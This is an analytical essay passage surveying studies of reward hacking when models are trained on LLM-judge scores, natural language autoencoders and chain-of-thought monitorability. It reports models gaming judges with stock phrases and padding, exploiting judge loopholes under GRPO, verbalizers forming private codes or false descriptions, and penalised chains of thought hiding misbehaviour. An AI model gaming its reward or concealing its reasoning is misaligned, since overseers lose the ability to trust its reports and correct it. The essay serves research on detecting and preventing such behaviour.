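A score can rank ordinary explanations well and still be a poor training target. Suppose a judge is right about 999 of every 1,000 explanations a model writes, and the other one is a bad explanation containing a phrase that the judge always accepts. The judge would be 99.9% accurate in a test on ordinary explanations. But in reinforcement learning, every explanation with that phrase earns the full reward, so the model learns to use it more often. Eventually the judge may be wrong about most of the model's explanations, even though the judge hasn't changed.

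### Stock phrases and partial credit

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system in which a language model reviewed contract clauses, flagged faulty ones and gave a rationale for each. A judge scored each rationale by comparing it with a human reviewer's. Another language model, the optimiser, repeatedly rewrote the reviewing model's prompt and kept the versions that scored higher. The judge gave heavy weight to certain stock terms, and the optimiser arrived at a prompt that made the reviewing model begin every rationale with a preamble full of them. The share of rationales that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system became no more precise at finding faulty clauses.

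Some of that rise may have corrected earlier mistakes, because the judge had also failed a sound rationale for lacking a stock phrase, but the new score was still a poor measure of the quality of the reasoning. Searching over prompts was enough to find the flaw, without any training of the model's weights.

Wahi tried the obvious remedy, a better judge, on the related task of rating the quality of computer code, with limited success. Four rounds of changes to the judge's instructions left its exact agreement with reference ratings between 42.6% and 46.3%, never above its starting level. Making the judge write its reasons before its rating raised agreement to 51.9%. A model tuned to human ratings had supplied 39 of the 54 reference ratings, so these figures only partly measure agreement with people. As a safeguard, Wahi prefers mechanical checks that can overrule the judge. He also plants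 test cases that a system can pass only by cheating, so that a perfect score reveals it.

Rubrics have a different weakness. A rubric that awards points for separate criteria can reward a response for covering many of them without solving the problem. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models*, saw this when they trained a model with 4 billion parameters on open-ended science questions. Averaging the criteria encouraged partial credit and overly long responses. Their alternative adds the correctness of the final answer, with a weight w that dominates the rest:

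reward = [w × (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) + weights of the criteria met] ÷ (w + weights of all criteria)

The following example has 14 criteria with a weight of 1 each, and sets w to 14.

| Response | Criteria met | Final answer | Average of the criteria | Reward with the answer included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, touches on many points | 10 of 14 | Wrong | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Short and direct | 5 of 14 | Right | 0.36 | 0.68 |

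On an open-ended version of GPQA, the model scored 16.3% before this training, 18.7% after training on the average of the criteria and 23.6% after training on the combined reward. Training on a third reward, a judge's single verdict of right or wrong, lowered the score to 9.8%, which Chen and colleagues attribute to reward hacking.

The remedy partly returns to the first view of a good explanation, and it requires a reference answer. It also gives flawed positives a high minimum score. In the example, a lucky guess that met none of the criteria would earn 0.5, more than the long response with a wrong answer. Developers who use the remedy accept one known weakness to reduce another, which may be sensible if padding is the bigger problem on their task.

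### Predicting which flaw training will find

Testing a judge on bad responses reveals which of them it accepts, but not which of them a model will learn to write. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, show that the second question has a fairly simple answer, at least in a controlled setting. Their judges compare a model's answer to a mathematics problem with the reference answer, and some of them accept certain responses that make no attempt at the problem. Training can reinforce such a pattern only if the model writes it and the judge then accepts it. The researchers call the product of the two rates exposure:

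exposure = (share of responses that show the pattern) × (share of those that the judge accepts)

Suppose a training step uses 256 responses. A pattern that appears in 4% of them and fools the judge 30% of the time earns about 3.1 rewards per step. A pattern that appears in 0.3% and fools the judge 90% of the time earns about 0.7. The model should learn the first pattern sooner, although a test of the judge alone would suggest the second, because it fools the judge more often.

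Lyu and colleagues ran GRPO 36 times with seven judges. In 12 runs the model learned to exploit its judge, and each time it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. Predicting that pattern from the judge's acceptance rate alone would have been right in 6 of the 12 runs, and from the model's own habits alone in 2. The researchers also recorded predictions before ten further runs and were right in nine.

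Higher overall accuracy did little to protect a judge from exploitation. Of two related judges, models exploited the more accurate one in all three runs on hard problems and the less accurate judge in only one run. In 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the problems, models exploited the judge in seven of the runs on hard problems and in none of those on easy ones. This is because, under GRPO, a response that fools the judge on a hard problem may be the only one in its group to earn a reward. Such a response's advantage was about 2.6 times what it would have been on an easy problem.

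The forecast covers only the first flaw. Once most responses in a group use the same trick, the group's average reward rises to that trick's acceptance rate, and another trick that fools the judge more often can replace the first. This replacement happened in several runs.

The researchers also had to make the patterns common artificially. The original model, with 1.5 billion parameters, produced any of the 14 patterns in 19 of 174,760 responses, so they added these patterns to its fine-tuning data. In control runs without this step, no exploitation occurred within 300 training steps. The study therefore shows which known flaw becomes dominant once a model has several of them. It doesn't estimate how often exploitation occurs in ordinary training runs, and it can't identify flaws that nobody has thought to test for.

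### Calibrated judges

Some judges' scores stay more meaningful under training. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained a model on scores from a judge that reads a solution, without seeing the reference answer, and returns the probability that the final answer is correct. The judge is calibrated, so about 80% of the solutions it scores 0.8 are correct. To calibrate it, they average its probabilities over both orders of the options "correct" and "incorrect", then adjust them with two parameters fitted to 1,024 labelled solutions by other models.

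They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model and tested it on 500 MATH problems. One set of runs used ordinary training problems, and the other used only problems the model had solved in at most three of eight attempts. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Reward | Trained on ordinary problems | Trained on hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72.2 | 72.2 |
| Random | 72.8 | Not tested |
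| Comparison judge | 75.5 | Not tested |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8 | 74.1 |
| Answer key | 76.9 | 75.3 |
| Answer key, plus the judge's credit for good steps | Not tested | 75.7 |

On ordinary problems, the judge was as good a reward as the answer key. On hard problems it trailed the answer key by 1.2 points, which is not statistically significant with one run per reward. Agnihotri and Kapoor still treat the gap as real because it also appeared in accuracy on the training problems. The judge had become overconfident on hard problems, giving answers an average probability of 0.28 of being right when only 17% were.

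The runs on hard problems also gave partial credit for the steps before the first error. The judge predicts which step contains that error, and a solution with a wrong answer earns up to half a mark, in proportion to the share of steps before it. If the judge is certain that the answer is wrong and that the first error is in the third of four steps, the solution gets 0.25. To test whether these errors were real, the researchers had the original model finish failed solutions from just before the predicted step and from just after it. Including the step cut the success rate from 13.3% to 6.9%, while including a randomly chosen step made no difference.

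The researchers found no reward hacking. On ordinary problems, the average reward stayed slightly below the model's true accuracy for all 100 steps, and on hard problems the judge accepted 9% to 10% of wrong answers throughout. It is less clear that calibration was the reason. The comparison judge uses the same underlying model and the same adjustments but lacks special training for such decisions. It was less well calibrated during training, yet its average reward also stayed below the true accuracy, and the policy trained with it was not significantly worse. The runs were also short, at 50 or 100 steps. Lyu and colleagues' control runs had no exploitation in 300 steps even with judges known to be easy to fool, so a small model may not have had time to find a flaw. The judge comes from the researchers' own company, and it mostly scores whether answers are right, so it is unclear how well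 it would rate whole explanations.

### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is trained on a score with no judge in it and no reward for a convincing style. It therefore makes a useful test of whether the trouble comes from judges in particular. While a language model processes text, it represents its state at each token as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model to turn such a list into words and back again:

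1. The verbalizer receives an activation and writes a short description of it.
2. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation.
3. The verbalizer earns a higher reward the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original.
4. The reconstructor trains at the same time, learning to rebuild activations from the verbalizer's latest descriptions.

The reward is the squared distance between the original activation h and the rebuilt one ĥ, with a minus sign:

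reward = −‖h − ĥ‖²

To report progress, the researchers compare the average error with the error from always guessing the average activation:

variance explained = 1 − (average squared distance) ÷ (average squared distance when guessing the average)

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. If h is (0.6, 0.8) and ĥ is (0.8, 0.6), the squared distance is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. If guessing the average gives a squared distance of 0.40, the variance explained is 1 − 0.08/0.40 = 0.8.

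This is like the scores of the fourth view, except that the reader recovers a state of the model instead of an answer. An NLA might therefore even distinguish A from D in the pens example. If D's model copies £8 from the note, a description of its state just before the answer could mention the note, regardless of what the model writes.

#### What the descriptions can reveal

Anthropic used NLAs to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version sometimes replied in Russian to a prompt written in English. The NLA descriptions showed that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker long before it replied, and the researchers then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language. In another test, the model was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to mention a mouse,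 rebuilt an activation from each version of the description, and added the difference between the two activations to the model's state. The model dropped "rabbit" and usually rhymed with "mouse" or "house", although the edit worked cleanly only about half the time.

Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, add evidence that the descriptions do more than paraphrase the prompt. They used copies of four models, each fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without stating it. When the copies were given identical text, the descriptions named the copy's own secret word at 12% to 25% of positions and another copy's word at 2.8% at most. A verbalizer that only guessed from the text could not produce this difference.

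#### High reconstruction, few claims that matter

The reward doesn't require a description to be true, or even readable. In some early runs, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw the text turn to gibberish while reconstruction improved. They now first fine-tune both copies on summaries written by Claude, and they penalise the verbalizer for drifting from that style. Writing quality still fell steadily during training.

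Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that successful reconstruction shows only that a description identifies an activation, not that it describes what the activation does. Similarly, a library's shelf mark leads to exactly one book but reveals little about its contents. The descriptions may still be true, but another test has to establish whether they are.

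Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, supplies one for a publicly released NLA that describes Qwen2.5-7B. He measures how closely the original and rebuilt activations point in the same direction, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The descriptions scored 0.84. He then changed one specific claim at a time to a false alternative and measured the drop:

reliance on a claim = score of the description − score with that claim changed

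A drop from 0.84 to 0.83, for example, would mean that the reconstruction hardly depends on the claim. Of 1,517 claims, only 2.1% caused a drop of more than 0.05, and only 4.2% caused a drop of more than 0.02. Paraphrasing a whole description did little harm, whereas masking its content words ruined the reconstruction. The reconstruction therefore depended mostly on the general topic.

The figure of about 2% is a lower bound, because in a control where the activation did contain the topic, the method detected it only 28% of the time. Dividing 2.1% by 0.28 gives 7.5%, which is a rough correction at best but still a small minority of the claims. Some of the other claims may be true but redundant, because the rest of the description already conveys the same information. Even so, a figure this low means that the score gives almost no support to any one specific claim.

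*How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an NLA trained to start from false descriptions. It was first fine-tuned on summaries in which Claude had been asked to make every statement false, then trained on the reconstruction reward as usual. The resulting NLA explained 68% of the variance, even though 99.3% of its claims were judged false. One that started from honest summaries explained 70%. Claude had usually still quoted the last word of the text correctly, and this may have been enough. An NLA that started from only the final paragraph of each summary, the part about the last word, reached 67%. However, the reward quickly removed material that was merely useless. When every summary ended with a call for the destruction of Carthage, that sentence disappeared within the first 100 training iterations.

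#### Private codes between writer and reader

False statements can also carry information about an activation. For example, a verbalizer might write "the pens are blue" whenever an activation represents a price of £8, and the reconstructor might learn the connection. Training would then reinforce the false statement because the reconstruction depends on it. A person who reads the description would be misinformed about the pens and wouldn't learn the price.

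To look for such codes, Dingeto built artificial texts from templates, so that he knew every fact in them. He compared how often the reconstruction depended on a claim with how often the claim was true. In all five runs of standard training, the reconstruction depended on some claims 30 to 80 percentage points more often than they were true. He then replaced the reconstructor with one that had never seen the verbalizer's descriptions. The share of coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect, so the codes depended on the two models having trained together. Hase and colleagues had worried about the same problem when they trained a simulator alongside the model it was meant to simulate.

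Natural NLAs may not have this problem to the same degree. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the NLAs' descriptions, shuffled them and translated them into French, and reconstruction got only slightly worse. In the released NLA that Dingeto audited, most of the missing facts weren't in the activation, so the verbalizer was inventing details rather than encoding them. Descriptions with either failure get high scores, but testing them with a different reconstructor would reveal only the codes.

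An NLA can also raise its score by quoting the original text. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) gave a verbalizer the activations at 12 consecutive positions. Its descriptions repeated an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens of the original text, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the text, instead of a description, explained 64% of the variance, against about 80% for this NLA. This is a new form of leakage, although their other tests showed little harm from it.

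#### When more training stops helping

Bazzani and Mossing tested how useful the descriptions were at intervals during training. In one test, Qwen3-8B answered MATH problems without writing any working, and a judge checked whether the description named a technique that the model could plausibly have used. In another, the judge used descriptions of old prose to infer when it was written. Scores on every test rose sharply over the first 100 iterations. Between iterations 100 and 500, scores on these two tests fell while the reconstruction reward kept rising. The researchers suggest that details that helped more with reconstruction replaced details useful to a person. Other abilities, such as revealing a secret word, kept improving for most of the training, so the reward did not stop being useful at any single point.

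Studies disagree on whether more training makes the descriptions less truthful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly flat in their Claude models. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that the share of true claims fell from 21% to 7.6% for the NLA that started from honest summaries. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, also reports that unsupported details increased, although the descriptions became more useful. The latter two results come from other models, and the experiment with honest summaries used a fifth of the usual training documents, so differences in scale may explain some of the disagreement.

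To reward truth directly, Bazzani and Mossing had a judge compare each description with the text and several possible continuations, then added a bonus for true claims and a penalty for false ones. When they used this factuality reward throughout training, false claims became rarer mainly because the descriptions became vague. For example, one text announced a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary NLA wrongly placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola in Chicago, while the NLA trained for accuracy described a "likely university setting". For the pens, "a question about buying something" would avoid false claims in the same way. The researchers therefore applied the factuality reward only for a final 50 iterations. Accuracy improved substantially, and their measure of vagueness rose only from 3.2 to 3.6.

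Dingeto also tried rewarding the verbalizer for claims that the reconstruction depends on. Two training methods raised this reward, but his separate test of individual claims found no improvement. The verbalizer had merged and rearranged its sentences, which changed the units counted in the reward.

#### Changing the target or the model

Chen keeps reconstruction but models the full distribution of activations that fit a description, instead of a single best guess. The method, Flow-NLA, rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that make the real activation likely. It can therefore distinguish descriptions that the standard reward scores equally. For example, suppose one description fits activations of −1 and +1 equally often, and another fits 0 three quarters of the time and −2 and +2 one eighth of the time each. For both, the best single guess is 0 and the average squared error is 1. On three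 families of models, Flow-NLA preserved the gains in usefulness and limited the growth in unsupported claims and bad writing.

Dingeto's remedy, RECAP, changes the training of the model that the NLA describes. It adds a term that keeps chosen facts in a form that a simple linear probe can read. In the artificial texts, new NLAs then described those facts correctly and the private codes disappeared. On Pythia-160M, a small real model, the NLA still stated the chosen facts correctly less than half the time, but a separate probe could catch the mistakes. Given a true claim and a false one, the probe scored the true claim higher 96% of the time, compared with 82% on a model trained without RECAP. The figure was still 95% when an adversary edited the false descriptions to raise their reconstruction score. RECAP protects only facts that a developer has chosen in advance, so it gives up much of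 an NLA's appeal, which is that it can reveal something nobody was looking for.

### The case for leaving chains of thought unscored

Developers also read chains of thought to find out what a model is doing. If a model writes that it will alter the tests instead of fixing the program, they can intervene. A chain of thought is useful evidence partly because the model has not been rewarded for making it look good, and training on a score of the text would introduce that reward.

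When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), it said that it could not train the chain of thought to comply with policies or please users because it wanted to read the model's thoughts unaltered. Anthropic reported in *Claude's Extended Thinking* (February 2025) that it did not apply its usual character training to the thinking of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, partly to give the model more freedom in its reasoning. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI recommend against strong training pressure on chains of thought, even if it would make models better. The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from several companies and research institutes, calls the ability to monitor models through their chains of thought fragile and asks developers to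 consider it when they choose how to train. Experiments have shown that penalising signs of misbehaviour in the chain of thought can remove the signs while the misbehaviour continues.

This position still allows some scoring of explanations. Chen, Lin and colleagues apply their rubric only to the response that follows the reasoning, and a developer could likewise score only a justification written for users. Training on the justification may still affect the reasoning, because the same weights produce both. NLAs usually avoid this problem because their training leaves the model under study unchanged.

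Leaving a chain of thought unscored removes one source of distortion, but the text still isn't a record of the model's computation and may not be informative. Outcome rewards also shape it. After training on answers alone, one of Yu and colleagues' small models wrote only a phrase copied from its instructions. Šekrst and Geld compare chains of thought with NLA descriptions because in both cases people treat words that training has tied to a process as a report on that process.

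Researchers who train on chains of thought can reply that rewarding faithfulness differs from rewarding text that looks good. A judge would reward D for hiding its use of the note, whereas Counterfactual Simulation Training would penalise D for hiding it. Rewards for causal importance and the experiments in CHIVE also depend on what the model does rather than on how convincing its text is.

The distinction is sound, and an argument against rewarding appearances doesn't automatically apply to these methods, but the distinction isn't enough by itself. The reward for NLAs doesn't depend on appearances either. It compares a description with a real internal state, yet most specific claims made no measurable difference to the reward. A reward for faithfulness can have a similar gap wherever the test changes one influence and the chain of thought makes claims about many others. It may also depend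 on a simulator, which is a language model with its own flaws. Keeping the simulator fixed should at least prevent the kind of private code that arises when writer and reader train together, and a second simulator that took no part in training could check for other kinds.

Even when scoring the chain of thought successfully teaches a model to mention planted cues, those mentions are no longer independent evidence that it would mention other influences. Developers would have to test the model on influences that training didn't cover. Hase and Potts's results are encouraging for new planted cues but much weaker for general questions, and monitoring depends on the more general ability. Until faithfulness rewards can produce that ability, it is safer to apply them to separate explanations or to experimental copies of a model, and to leave the chain of thought that developers monitor unscored.
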